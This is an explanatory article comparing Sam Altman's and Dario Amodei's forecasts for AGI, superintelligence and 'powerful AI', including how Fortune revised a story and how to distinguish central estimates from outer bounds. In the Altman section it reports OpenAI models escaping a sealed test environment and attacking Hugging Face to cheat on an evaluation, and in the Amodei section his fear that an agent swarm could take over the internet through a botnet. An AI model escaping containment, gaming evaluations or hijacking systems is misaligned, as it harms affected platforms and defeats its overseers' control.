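# Sam Altman's 2030 AI forecast and the shorter timelines of rival AI leaders

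## What Fortune reported and how to read a forecast about AI

The heads of the leading artificial intelligence (AI) companies often forecast when machines will match or overtake people at mental work, and journalists like to compare their dates. Fortune, an American business magazine, published one such comparison on 21 June 2026, Quiroz-Gutierrez's *Sam Altman thinks AI will surpass human intelligence by 2030*. It reported that Altman, who runs the AI company OpenAI, would be very surprised if no model could do things people cannot by 2030. The headline continued, "His rival AI billionaires say it'll be even sooner." Most of the article is about Altman, and three sentences cover his rivals.

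Altman is the chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. *The rate of change has really been astonishing* (Moore, 2026) still described him as chief executive on 1 December 2026. Dario Amodei, a former OpenAI employee, is chief executive of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Elon Musk founded the AI company xAI and heads the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX. Demis Hassabis co-founded DeepMind, now Google's AI laboratory, and shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in chemistry for AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins.

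Hassabis was still chief executive of Google DeepMind when the June article came out. On 5 August 2026, *The next chapter of our AI momentum* (Pichai and Hassabis, 2026) announced that he would become the laboratory's chair and chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company, while continuing to lead the drug discovery company Isomorphic Labs. According to *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (Nolan, 2026), Koray Kavukcuoglu took over daily operations as a senior vice president, without the title of chief executive.

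### AGI and superintelligence

Hassabis told staff in August that he believed artificial general intelligence (AGI) was close. AGI is AI that matches people across the full range of mental work, whereas earlier programs could only do specific tasks, such as playing chess or translating. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans or, by some definitions, all of humanity together.

Neither term has a settled definition, and even brief definitions in news stories differ. The Cyprus Mail (2026) described AGI as intelligence comparable to that of humans across a broad range of tasks. Barfield (2025), in *Startups and academics clash*, used the phrase "human-or-better intelligence". Windows Central described it as AI that aims to perform any intellectual task a human can. A system that did most office work well but could not learn an unfamiliar trade would arguably be AGI by the Cyprus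 Mail's definition but not by Windows Central's.

The spread is wider for superintelligence. Altman's 2030 remark came from an interview with the German newspaper Die Welt, and a transcript of the broadcast on Dailymotion shows that the interviewer asked about AI that is cleverer than humans in every respect. Altman replied that once AI could make scientific discoveries that people cannot make on their own, it would start to feel like something he could properly call superintelligence. That is a much lower bar, because an AI could make such discoveries and still be worse than a ten-year-old at many other things.

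### Two versions of one article

Fortune.com first published a version of the June article on 26 September 2025, according to a one-line note at the end of the article. The interview took place that same week. TechSpot's *Sam Altman predicts Artificial General Intelligence by 2030* recounts that Jan Philipp Burgard, Die Welt's editor-in-chief, spoke to Altman in Berlin, where Altman was collecting an award from the publisher Axel Springer. For the June version, Quiroz-Gutierrez added that the interview took place "in late 2025", so an attentive reader can date it. The headline and nearly all of the text stayed the same.

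The September text survives on a Fortune page with its original date. A second copy, in English, accompanies Fortune China's *山姆·奥尔特曼:AI将在2030年前超越人类智力*, a Chinese translation of the story, and the wording matches. These are the passages that changed, along with one that should have:

| Passage | 26 September 2025 | 21 June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Musk's view | AI will surpass the smartest human "by next year" | Money "will stop being relevant at some point in the future" |
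| Altman on OpenAI's newest model | It is already smarter than he is | Absent from the article's text |
| When surprising models may arrive | "as soon as 2026" | "as soon as this year" |
| OpenAI and Oracle's plans | Five new data center complexes in the US | Absent |
| Altman's appearance at a Texas data center | "this week" | "this week" |

The outdated "this week" is harmless, but another leftover phrase could mislead readers. Altman's line about scientific discoveries begins "In another couple of years", which in September 2025 meant roughly the autumn of 2027. A reader who counts from the June article's date would get mid-2028 instead.

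The June version also has no newer forecast from Altman, although Fortune had printed one. In February 2026, *Sam Altman says not even the CEO's job is safe from AI* (Angelo, 2026) reported Altman's prediction that AI would soon do a chief executive's work better than he could. The June version therefore shows what Altman thought nine months earlier, which is a long time in AI.

### The evidence about the rivals

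The change to the Musk sentence matters most because the article is about forecast dates, and the change removed his. In September, Quiroz-Gutierrez wrote that Musk expected AI to surpass the smartest human by 2026. By June 2026, when that deadline was about six months away, the remark about money had replaced the forecast.

Rogelberg (2026), in *Despite his new trillionaire status*, traces that remark to a conversation between Musk and the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis. Diamandis posted the clip the day before SpaceX's stock market launch on 12 June (Quiroz-Gutierrez has it just after). Musk argued that AI and robots will produce so many goods and services that output will outgrow the money supply, prices will fall, and eventually nobody will need currency. This is a claim about economics, and "at some point in the future" fits any timetable for AI. A month later Musk gave a year, telling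 The Economist that money would not matter in 2036, as Oluka (2026), in *Elon Musk Says Money Will Become Irrelevant Within a Decade*, and Fortune (2026) reported. That is six years after Altman's 2030, but it doesn't show that Musk expects slower progress in AI, because money could become irrelevant long after machines outthink people.

Fortune had already covered a more useful forecast for comparison, in a story about retirement savings. On Diamandis's podcast in January, Musk predicted that AI would surpass "the intelligence of all humans combined" by 2030. He gave the same year as Altman, but for a far bigger event.

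Fortune's June article does give a date for Amodei's forecast, saying AI will beat humans "in almost everything" by 2027. Those words link to an Ars Technica story from January 2025, which puts the moment shortly *after* 2027. "I don't know if it'll be 2027," Amodei said at Davos that month. He thought it plausible that it would take longer, though not much longer. Windows Central quoted this under a headline that also included "by 2027". Fortune presented Amodei's hedged guess, by then 17 months old, as a firm deadline.

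Hassabis appears in neither version. Quiroz-Gutierrez mentions other researchers and chief executives who expect "significant progress in just a couple of years", but names only Amodei and Musk. Significant progress, which Altman also expected, is much less than surpassing human intelligence.

The word "sooner" in the June headline rests on one dated claim. The headline may still be right, since the Musk forecast in the September text fell well before 2030, but a reader can't tell from the June text alone.

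### What a forecast has to state

The forecasts differ in kind, so better sourcing alone would not have made them comparable. To compare two of them, a reader needs to know what exactly has to happen (the threshold), by what date, how confident the forecaster is, and whether a system that exists only inside a company counts.

The threshold is the part of a forecast most easily lost in retelling. Speaking to Die Welt, Altman described extraordinarily capable models that do things people cannot do. Fortune's headline described this as AI surpassing human intelligence. TechSpot called it AGI in its headline and "an actual superintelligent AI" in the text. Those are three different events, and Altman's own words arguably describe a fourth. Taken literally, his words set a rather low bar, since chess programs have done things no human can do for decades. He clearly meant more than that, but readers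 have to guess how much more. Amodei's "almost everything" is stricter in one way, because a system that made great discoveries but botched ordinary tasks would meet Altman's threshold and not Amodei's.

Dates in forecasts are often imprecise. "By 2030" can mean before the year begins or before it ends, and Altman's other phrase, "by the end of this decade", doesn't fully settle which. Relative dates such as "next year" become misleading as soon as someone reprints them. It also helps to know when the forecaster spoke, because people who make forecasts at different times have seen different models. Amodei's remark is eight months older than Altman's.

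An AI company may have built better models than it has released. Both versions of the Fortune article mention that OpenAI had models more advanced than GPT-5, its newest public model in September 2025, but lacked the computing infrastructure to release them. Nolan reported in August 2026 that Google's flagship Gemini 3.5 Pro was months behind its planned June launch, while Hassabis was already praising the unreleased Gemini 4 in a note to staff. A forecaster who counts such internal systems can honestly name an earlier date than one who waits for a public launch, but outsiders cannot check the claim until the launch. Altman's sentence begins "if we don't have", and "we" could mean OpenAI's staff or the whole world.

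### Central estimates and outer bounds

Confidence is the easiest part of a forecast to misread, because people express it in ordinary speech and reporters tend to leave it out. A *central estimate* is the date a forecaster thinks most likely, or the date that is as likely to be too early as too late. An *outer bound* is a date by which the forecaster strongly expects the event to have happened, and would be surprised if it hadn't. A person's outer bound is always later than their central estimate.

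An invented case shows how much this can matter. Ruth and Tomas are engineers who agree about everything to do with AI. They have the same threshold in mind, a publicly available system that can do any office job, and early in 2026 they hold identical beliefs about when it will arrive:

| By the end of | Chance that the system exists |
|---|---|
| 2026 | 20% |
| 2027 | 50% |
| 2028 | 70% |
| 2029 | 82% |
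| 2030 | 90% |

The remaining 10% covers every later year and the possibility that it never happens. A reporter asks Ruth when she expects the system, and she answers 2027, the year the chance reaches 50%. Another reporter asks Tomas by what year he would be surprised not to have it. Tomas counts a 10% chance as a surprise, so he answers 2030. Newspapers could then report that Tomas predicts 2030 and his rival predicts an earlier date, even though the two would accept exactly the same bets.

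The three-year gap between Ruth's date and Tomas's comes entirely from the question each one answered. The gap would be wider if Tomas gave a 95% bound instead of a 90% one, since the 95% bound on this table falls somewhere after 2030. A reader who heard only "2030" could not work back to 2027 without the whole table, which forecasters almost never supply. The two kinds of date also differ in how often they should be missed. If Ruth is well calibrated, meaning that events she gives a 50% chance happen about half the time, then about half of her central estimates will turn out too early, so one miss is only weak evidence against her. Tomas should miss only about one time in ten, so a miss by him is stronger evidence of poor judgment.

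Altman's 2030 is an outer bound. In the Dailymotion transcript, the interviewer presses him for a particular year, and he answers that precise dates are difficult before saying what would leave him "very surprised". Amodei's remark at Davos is closer to a loose central estimate, somewhere around 2027 or a little after. Fortune therefore compared Altman's outer bound with something near the middle of Amodei's expectations. The gap of about three years is roughly the same as the one Ruth and Tomas produced without disagreeing at all.

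The June article ends with Altman's remark about discoveries that people cannot make on their own, which he would start to call superintelligence. He thought those would become "very plausible" in another couple of years. Counted from September 2025, that is about 2027, the year the same article gives for Amodei. This doesn't establish that Altman and Amodei agreed in 2025, because the thresholds differ and Altman gave no central estimate. He gave Die Welt none for the 2030 statement, and "very plausible" is weaker than likely.

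## Sam Altman: from 2030 to AGI by the end of 2026

Altman made his 2030 forecast in a single sentence, quoted by Fortune. He said he would be "very surprised" if "by the end of this decade, by 2030", we "don't have extraordinarily capable models that do things that we ourselves cannot do".

That is an outer bound, and Altman's other remarks from 2025 suggest that his central estimate was well before 2030. In the same interview, he estimated that AI would pass his test for superintelligence, making discoveries that people can't make on their own, around the autumn of 2027. In January 2025, he told Bloomberg Businessweek that AGI would probably arrive during Donald Trump's presidential term, which ends in January 2029.

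### Forecasts from 2024 and 2025

A year before the Berlin interview, Altman's forecast was later and much less precise. In *The Intelligence Age*, a September 2024 blog essay, he wrote that superintelligence was possible in "a few thousand days" and might take longer (quoted in Fortune, 2025). Two thousand days after publication is March 2030, and three thousand is December 2032, so 2030 was about the earliest year consistent with his forecast.

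He was bolder about AGI. In December 2024 he guessed that it would come "sooner than most people in the world think" and would "matter much less". Heath's *Sam Altman lowers the bar for AGI* contrasted this with OpenAI's statement, nearly two years earlier, that AGI could "elevate humanity". The headline isn't quite fair, since a forecaster can expect AGI to change less without lowering the threshold for it. But the remark did make an early date easier to defend, because people could no longer object that the world still looked normal.

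In the same month as the Bloomberg forecast, Altman wrote in a blog post that he was confident OpenAI knew "how to build AGI as we have traditionally understood it". Futurism pointed out that there was hardly a traditional understanding of AGI. OpenAI had used an economic definition, while Altman had once called AGI a "magic intelligence in the sky". He also predicted in the post that the first AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, might join the workforce in 2025. Some enthusiasts concluded that OpenAI had already made the decisive breakthrough in secret, and Altman asked them to lower their expectations.

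Altman's fullest statement from 2025 is *The Gentle Singularity*, an essay published in June. It opens by declaring that humanity is "past the event horizon", the boundary around a black hole beyond which nothing can turn back, and that "the takeoff has started". After this dramatic opening, its dated forecasts are fairly modest. Altman wrote that agents that do real mental work had arrived in 2025, that systems that "figure out novel insights" would likely follow in 2026, and that robots that do tasks in the real world might come in 2027. He gave no year for superintelligence, saying only that humanity was close to building it.

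In August, when CNBC asked him about GPT-5, OpenAI's new model, Altman said AGI was "not a super useful term" because rapid progress had made the concept harder to define, according to Newsio's *Sam Altman now says AGI … is ‘not a super useful term’* (2025). Goldman (2025), in *AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley’s latest vibe shift*, contrasted this with his confidence in January. The complaint is reasonable, but he made it seven months after using the term in a forecast, and it left readers with no agreed way to check that forecast.

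OpenAI did not use the word in its next forecasts. In October 2025, Altman and the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, set two goals: an AI system able to work as a research intern by September 2026, and an automated AI researcher, able to carry out research projects without human help, by March 2028. Altman warned that the company might miss these targets. They are still more useful than most of his predictions, because each gives a month and describes a job that people can check whether the system can do. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had reached the intern goal.

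Late in 2025, Altman suggested on the Big Technology Podcast that AGI might already have "whooshed by", Windows Central reported. If so, his January forecast came true about three years before the end of Trump's term.

### Forecasts from 2026

Early in 2026, Altman told Forbes that "we basically have built AGI, or very close to it". A few days later he explained that he had meant this as "a spiritual statement, not a literal one". The Verge quoted both remarks in *Sam Altman kinda-sorta-almost declares AGI*. In the same clarification, Altman said that AGI would still take "a lot of medium-sized breakthroughs", though no big one, but he gave no date for any of them.

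Angelo quotes Altman telling the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi that February that OpenAI might be "only a couple of years away from early versions of true superintelligence", which would mean early 2028. In the same speech he predicted, without giving a date, that superintelligence would outdo him as chief executive "at some point on its development curve".

Altman also told the summit that by the end of 2028 more of the world's "intellectual capacity" could be inside data centers than outside them. This is a claim about total capacity, so it differs from Angelo's reading that AI would surpass the intelligence of most humans. If data centers ran twenty billion copies of a mediocre office assistant, they might well hold more intellectual capacity than eight billion people do, even if no single copy was as good as a competent accountant. That depends on how intellectual capacity is added up,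 which Altman didn't specify.

In July he used another term, telling the Relentless podcast, "We are now, like, in the singularity," and adding, "This is the moment." The singularity is a hypothetical period in which machines overtake people and technology changes too fast for anyone to predict. In *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) compared this with the view of Ray Kurzweil, the futurist who popularized the idea. In 2005 Kurzweil predicted human-level AI around 2029 and a merger of people and computers around 2045, with an unmistakable break between the old world and the new. Altman instead expects a gradual change that feels normal while it is happening. In *奥尔特曼最新访谈*, a Chinese summary of the interview, 茄子 (2026) reports that he described a continuing exponential curve without any single turning point.

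Brian Jackson, a research director at Info-Tech Research Group, disagreed with Altman in the Fortune article. The week before, OpenAI models had escaped from a sealed test environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face to cheat on an evaluation. Jackson accepted that they had crossed a boundary, but said that a singularity would also require AI to set its own goals and sustain itself. These models were still pursuing a task that people had given them, and OpenAI could shut them down. Jackson and Altman could both be right, because Jackson is judging AI's independence and Altman the pace of progress. But it is hard to think of an observation that would show that the singularity, as Altman describes it, had not begun.

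On a second podcast that week, *Invest Like the Best*, Altman said that AGI was very close. According to 龙's *Altman复盘OpenAI最艰难一年*, a Chinese account with a translated transcript, he thought OpenAI's model at the time, GPT-5.6, still fell short because it could not keep learning from experience as it worked or do complex physical tasks on its own. He also admitted that the standard for AGI had risen, and that he and his colleagues would have called such a model AGI if they had seen it in 2019.

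Altman then gave his shortest forecast in *Inside OpenAI's Reboot* (Heath, 2026), which TIME published on 26 August. He expected that by the end of 2026 OpenAI would have an internal system that he would call AGI. This is easier to fulfil than it sounds, because the system need not be available to the public and Altman himself decides whether it qualifies.

The end-of-2026 forecast is also hard to reconcile with his July interview on *Invest Like the Best*. He expected that in two to three years, between mid-2028 and mid-2029, robotics would have its "ChatGPT moment", when ordinary people can type an instruction and watch a robot carry it out. If AGI has to do complex physical tasks, the end of 2026 looks much too early. It seems more likely that he had stopped counting physical work than that he thought OpenAI's laboratories would be years ahead of anything the public could try.

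In December, Altman said on a podcast from the venture capital firm a16z that humanity was "on the eve of the singularity". He told the hosts that he couldn't make any confident prediction about 2029 (Sanders, 2026, *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*). According to 凤凰网's *奥特曼：我们正处在奇点前夜* (2026), a Chinese translation of the conversation, he expected the next generation of models, given enormous computing power and some form of feedback, to invent things that people previously could not. These might be as small as a video game or as large as a space elevator, and he thought the order in which they would arrive was very hard to guess.

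His doubt about 2029 doesn't conflict with the Die Welt statement, because a person can be nearly sure that AI will do remarkable things by a certain year and still have little idea what the world will look like. But the December interview introduced a new uncertainty. *Sam Altman says the singularity is near* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Altman wanted AI companies to agree on limits to how fast AI may improve itself. If they did, his dates would depend partly on those limits.

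### OpenAI announces the "AGI era"

OpenAI already had a definition of AGI that it could have applied. Its charter, which sets out the company's mission, describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This is stricter than the everyday meaning of the term because the systems must beat people, not just match them, but looser because they could be hopeless at anything nobody pays for. The word "most" is the difficult part, because counting jobs, hours or wages would give different answers and much paid work, such as nursing and bricklaying, is physical.

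On 3 September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, at first to a limited set of organizations. At the press briefing Greg Brockman, OpenAI's co-founder and president, suggested that people might look back on Astra as the arrival of AGI, and ended with "Welcome to the AGI era". Fried (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, reported that Brockman personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition.

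That falls short of a formal announcement, which Brockman declined to make. *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) quotes a report from The New Stack in which Brockman called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing". When a journalist asked whether OpenAI was officially declaring AGI, he answered that no contract depended on the term any longer and that it was now a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Altman had used the word "spiritual" in the same way when he took back a claim about AGI that he had just made to Forbes.

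OpenAI did publish evidence about what Astra could do. Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, reported that Astra scored 72.6% on part of OSWorld 2.0, which tests how well AI operates ordinary software, and took about 40 minutes per task. OpenAI's previous model scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes. Astra was much faster, but a model that fails more than a quarter of such tasks has not obviously outperformed people at most paid work.

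Astra also scored 98.6% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzles meant to show whether a model can generalize. Franzen warned against overinterpreting the score because OpenAI ran the model inside its own supporting software. Nvidia had already reached 100% on the public puzzles in August with a system it built around a model. The charter defines AGI in terms of work, which puzzles test only indirectly.

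Days before the launch, Altman told a podcast that AGI was "a very poorly defined term" and "like an irrelevant marketing term", according to *OpenAI Declares the AGI Era* (Hermes, 2026), an AI-written blog post that draws on coverage in The Guardian. The timing was awkward, but Altman and Brockman were closer than the post suggests when it presents their views as a flat contradiction. Brockman also called the term fuzzy, and Siegler noted that Altman, too, had said people might one day look back on this moment as the arrival of AGI.

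The stronger contradiction is between Altman's own statements. TIME reported on 26 August that he expected a system he would call AGI within about four months, and about a week later he called the term irrelevant. The two views are compatible if AGI is a loose label that will soon fit, but then the forecast gives little information about what the system will be able to do. Siegler thought Brockman was using AGI as a marketing term too, and blamed OpenAI for making the word so loaded. He gave more weight to another fact from the briefing, that earlier models had played a significant part in supervising Astra's training.

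### Altman's strongest case

Altman's best argument for early dates is also about AI helping to build AI, and it doesn't depend on a definition of AGI. In *The Gentle Singularity*, he says researchers have already made the least likely discoveries, the ones that led to models such as GPT-4 and o3. The remaining work should go faster because those models now help with the research. He calls this a "larval version of recursive self-improvement", since people still direct the work but each generation of tools helps them build the next. Useful models also bring in revenue, which pays for the data centers that train and run better ones. Later, robots might build the data centers.

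A forecaster who expects AI to keep speeding up research will name a much earlier date than one who extends the old pace in a straight line, even if they agree on how much work is left. Suppose that some threshold is ten years of research away at the 2025 pace. If AI immediately doubled the pace of all research but never increased it again, the work would take five years. If the pace instead started at its 2025 level and doubled every year, the work would take about three years. If it doubled every two years, the work would take a little over four.

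Some evidence supports Altman. He told *Invest Like the Best* that when OpenAI first sought huge amounts of computing power, most of the suppliers it approached said the plan was crazy. Demand then outgrew even OpenAI's expectations, and he concluded that the company had not bet enough. In his June 2025 essay, he predicted that AI systems would produce new insights in 2026. On 5 December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that their models had separately found mathematical weaknesses in the cryptography that protects the internet.

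The weak point is the inference that faster researchers will mean faster research. In the essay, Altman cites scientists who say AI has made them two or three times as productive, but a scientist who writes code three times as fast may still have to wait for a free computer to run it on. According to 茄子, Altman names transistors and electricity as the main physical limits on OpenAI's plans. In December he acknowledged that experts disagree widely about how much AI can speed up biology, where experiments are slow and data is scarce. Sanders says many researchers doubt a rapid takeoff for similar reasons.

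In June 2025 Altman wrote as though the remaining path was fairly clear, but eight months later he told Forbes that AGI needed many more medium-sized breakthroughs. Continual learning, which he listed as missing in July 2026, may be one of them. AI might well help researchers find it sooner, but nobody can predict when they will. His argument is a good reason to expect faster progress, but a much weaker reason to pick 2026 over 2028.

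### Which dates have really moved

These are the forecasts to which Altman attached some kind of date, with relative dates worked out from when he spoke:

| Altman spoke in | Event | Implied date | How firmly he put it |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Superintelligence | 2030 to 2032, or later | Possible |
| January 2025 | AGI | By January 2029 | Probable |
| September 2025 | Discoveries people can't make alone | About autumn 2027 | Very plausible |
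| September 2025 | Models that do things people can't | 2030 at the latest | Very surprised otherwise |
| February 2026 | Early versions of true superintelligence | About early 2028 | "May be" |
| February 2026 | Most intellectual capacity in data centers | End of 2028 | "Could", if OpenAI is right |
| August 2026 | An internal system he would call AGI | End of 2026 | Expected |

Altman's AGI date moved two years earlier, to the end of 2026, only if "during this presidential term" meant January 2029. The phrase covers every day from 20 January 2025 to 20 January 2029, and the midpoint of that period, 20 January 2027, is within three weeks of the end of 2026. He could have had the same year in mind all along and become more willing to name it. What he meant by AGI also changed between interviews. In late 2025 he said it had perhaps already gone by, in early 2026 that it still needed several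 breakthroughs, and that July that it still lacked physical skills.

His superintelligence forecasts are better evidence of a real change. In September 2024 the earliest date consistent with his words was around 2030, and by February 2026 he was talking about early 2028. Part of the shift comes from an easier threshold, because "early versions" of superintelligence should arrive before the full version. But that probably doesn't explain all of it, since OpenAI's models had improved a great deal in the seventeen months between the two statements.

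Altman's forecast did not get any earlier between Berlin and New Delhi. He said "another couple of years" in September 2025 and "a couple of years" five months later, so the implied date moved from autumn 2027 to early 2028. The phrase is too loose for this to count as a delay, and he was describing slightly different events. But if he says it again in 2027, it would be fair to ask why the number hasn't gone down.

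Altman's remarks about the singularity can't be read as dates. He said in June 2025 that humanity was past the event horizon, in July 2026 that it was in the singularity, and that December that it was on the eve of it. Taken literally, the December remark put the singularity further away than the July one had. The dates for OpenAI's research goals have not shifted in this way. When OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had its automated intern, it was still aiming for the automated AI researcher by March 2028, the month it had named a year earlier.

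## Dario Amodei: powerful AI by 2026 or 2027

Amodei has specified what he is forecasting much more precisely than Altman has. He calls it powerful AI and defined it in *Machines of Loving Grace*, an October 2024 essay about the benefits such systems could bring to medicine, poorer countries and other areas. He repeated the definition almost word for word in *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay about the risks.

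### The definition of powerful AI

To count as powerful AI, a system has to meet six conditions:

- It is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, including biology, programming, mathematics and writing. It can prove unsolved theorems and write extremely good novels.
- It can use whatever a person working remotely can use, from video and audio to a mouse, a keyboard and the internet, and does so with more skill than the most capable people.
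- It can take on a job lasting hours, days or weeks and finish it alone, asking questions when something is unclear, as a smart employee would.
- It needs no body, but it can operate existing robots and laboratory equipment through a computer.
- The hardware that trained it can run millions of copies, each working roughly 10 to 100 times as fast as a person.
- The copies can work on separate tasks or join forces on one.

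Amodei summarizes powerful AI as "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". "Country" refers to the number of copies. A million copies working at ten times human speed would do as much thinking as ten million people, and he specifies several million copies.

"Most relevant fields" allows the system to be weak at a few subjects, but the condition about remote work is stricter. It covers mundane jobs such as ordering materials, so a model that proved great theorems but kept ordering the wrong chemicals would not meet it. Amodei sets a lower bar for physical work than Altman did in July 2026. The number of copies depends mostly on hardware, and Amodei noted that projected computing clusters would be large enough by about 2027, so his definition partly determined his date. The definition does not require a public release, so an internal system would count.

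He avoids the term AGI because he finds it imprecise and thinks it has gathered too much hype and "sci-fi baggage". Instead of his term, powerful AI, The Decoder used AGI in its headline *Anthropic CEO thinks AGI in 2026 is possible*, and Glenn Lockwood, whose website lists industry leaders' forecasts, used superintelligence.

Anthropic has also used a less demanding definition of powerful AI. When the US government asked for advice on its AI Action Plan, Anthropic (2025) described systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners, but left out the millions of copies and the superhuman speed. A single AI system as capable as a brilliant scientist might meet that definition, while Amodei's would require a great many of them.

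### Dates from 2023 to 2025

In August 2023 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Amodei when AI would be roughly human-level. Amodei said it depended on the threshold and gave a date only for a low one. He thought that in two or three years a person might talk to a model for an hour and find it much like a generally well-educated human. The main thing that could prevent this, he said, was companies or governments deciding to slow down for safety. Such a model might still be unable to take over AI research or change the economy much, although he suspected that those thresholds would also be met within a few years.

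In the October 2024 essay, Amodei set a far higher threshold and wrote that powerful AI "could come as early as 2026", though it could also take much longer. This gives the earliest date he thought realistic, but not the date he thought likely. The Decoder took the hedge as an admission that he had no clear timeline either. That is a little harsh, because even naming 2026 was bold at the time.

At Davos in January 2025, Amodei guessed that AI would be better than people at almost everything around 2027 or a little later. The same month, according to Lockwood, he repeated the range of 2026 to 2027 in an essay about export controls and the Chinese company DeepSeek.

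In its statement on the Paris AI summit that February, Anthropic wrote that the country of geniuses would exist "possibly by 2026 or 2027" and "almost certainly no later than 2030". The 2030 date is an outer bound, and 2026 or 2027 is the closest thing to a central estimate, although "possibly" could also describe a 30% chance.

A month later, Anthropic expressed three levels of confidence about the same forecast. On the first page of its submission to the White House, dated 6 March 2025, it wrote that powerful AI "will be built during this Administration", which means by January 2029. On the next page it wrote that such systems "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027". In a web post announcing the submission, it wrote "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027" and credited this to Amodei's 2024 essay, although he had been less definite there. The difference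 between "could" and "will" mattered because Anthropic was also urging the government to aim for 50 gigawatts of new power for the AI industry by 2027.

The firm version of the forecast was still circulating in February 2026, when Patel described it to Amodei as Anthropic's prediction in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. Amodei didn't object, and recalled having written that "we'll get that in 2026, maybe 2027", which is more confident than what the essay says. But he called it a hunch and said that being off by a year or two wouldn't surprise him.

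### The forecasts of 2026

In the January 2026 essay, Amodei wrote that powerful AI could be "as little as 1–2 years away" but might also be considerably further out. A few paragraphs later, he gave it "a decent chance" of arriving in one to two years and "a very strong chance" of arriving in the next few. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) described this as his "strong belief" that the geniuses would arrive within a year or two, although he had expressed the stronger confidence only about the longer period.

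Amodei gave probabilities when Patel asked why he thought powerful AI was one year away and not ten. He put the chance of it arriving within ten years at 90%, and later at 95% or 99%. He also had a hunch, "more like a 50/50 thing", that it would take one to two years, or maybe one to three. If that means even odds by the end of the period, his central estimate was between early 2028 and early 2029. That is later than "2026 or 2027", though he may not have meant the figure so exactly. Elsewhere in the interview he expressed "very high conviction" that powerful AI would arrive within a few years.

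He also told Patel what made up the remaining 10%. About half was the risk of upheavals such as an invasion of Taiwan that destroys the world's chip factories. The other half was doubt about tasks whose results are hard to check, such as planning a mission to Mars, making a discovery like the gene-editing tool CRISPR, or writing a novel. He was far more confident about programming, where a computer can test whether the code works, and expected AI to handle it from start to finish in one or two years. But his definition of powerful AI includes writing novels and doing original science, so his doubt applies to part of what he is forecasting.

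Amodei told Patel, "I don't believe we're basically at AGI," around the time Altman was telling Forbes that OpenAI had basically built AGI. Amodei said everyone in Washington would know if a country of geniuses existed.

In June, Amodei (2026) wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that people would probably get powerful AI if the scaling laws, the trends linking computing power to AI ability, continued "for only a year or two longer". That points to a date between mid-2027 and mid-2028.

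On 12 September, Amodei published a blog post, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called on the industry to slow down. Ma (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei and AI whistleblower Jacob Coxon agree*, reported Amodei's view that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since the summer, mainly because AI was improving itself. He worried that in 6 to 12 months, between March and September 2027, a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. This forecast concerns one dangerous ability, which a swarm could have while still falling well short of powerful AI.

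That same month, Amodei called the "exponential" growth of AI a warning sign, according to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says "exponential" growth of AI* (2026). CBS titled its video of the interview with his admission that he hadn't appreciated how fast AI would progress. In February, he had told Patel that progress was roughly what he had expected, give or take a year or two.

If the companies heed the call to slow down, powerful AI could arrive later than Amodei predicted, even if he was right about how fast the technology could have moved. He had allowed for this in 2023, but in January he had described stopping or substantially slowing the technology as "fundamentally untenable", because competitors and authoritarian countries would carry on.

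### Why he expects it so soon

Amodei's argument starts with the scaling laws, which describe how models improve predictably as companies train them with more computing power and data. He and his Anthropic co-founders were among the first to document them. In a 2017 internal document, "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis", he argued that clever new methods matter much less than a few basics: computing power, the amount and variety of data, the length of training, a goal that works at any scale, and numerical stability. He told Patel that he still believes this. He sees the same pattern in reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practices tasks and is rewarded for success.

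In that later stage, he said, scores rise with the logarithm of the amount of training. If a model scores 40% on an exam and every tenfold increase in training adds 20 points, it would need ten times as much training to reach 60% and a hundred times as much to reach 80%. A company that multiplied its training by ten every year would see the score rise by a steady 20 points a year, a trend that is easy to extrapolate. If it could only double its training each year, the annual gain would fall to about six points. The trend stays smooth only while companies keep multiplying their training, so the forecast depends heavily on money. In 2023 Amodei told Patel that he expected spending on the largest models to grow about a hundredfold.

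In the January essay, Amodei recalled that three years earlier AI had struggled with elementary school arithmetic and could barely write a line of code. By the time of the essay, he wrote, some of the strongest engineers he had met were handing almost all their programming to AI. If exponential progress continued, he argued, it could not be more than a few years before AI was better than people at "essentially everything".

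This step is the least secure because extending a trend line can predict an exam score but can't show what score corresponds to a Nobel Prize winner. Amodei made a similar point in 2023, when he told Patel that the basic scaling laws are fairly predictable but specific abilities are much less so. He had also been surprised that models reach human level at very different times on different tasks. If that pattern holds, powerful AI will arrive only when models have the slowest-developing of the required skills, and extrapolating from average performance may give a date that is much too early.

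Amodei's own evidence showed a gap between AI at the start of 2026 and his definition of powerful AI. In a footnote, he cited an estimate by METR, an organization that tests AI, that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 could do tasks that take people about four hours, with 50% reliability. His definition requires tasks lasting weeks, and even one 40-hour week is ten times as long. Few employers would accept 50% reliability.

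Amodei argues that extrapolating from past progress probably gives too late a date, because AI now helps to build its successors. Axios reported in January that AI was doing 90% of the programming for Anthropic's products, including its own AI. In the essay, he wrote that models might be only one to two years away from building the next generation autonomously.

The effect on total progress was still modest. In February Amodei told Patel that coding models were speeding up the work by perhaps 15 to 20%, compared with 5% six months earlier. A constant 20% speed-up would cut two years of work to 20 months. Amodei expected the gain to snowball, but he also mentioned Amdahl's law, a computer science rule that speeding up one part of a job helps only as much as the remaining parts allow. If programming were half of AI research and became instantaneous, the research would still go only twice as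 fast.

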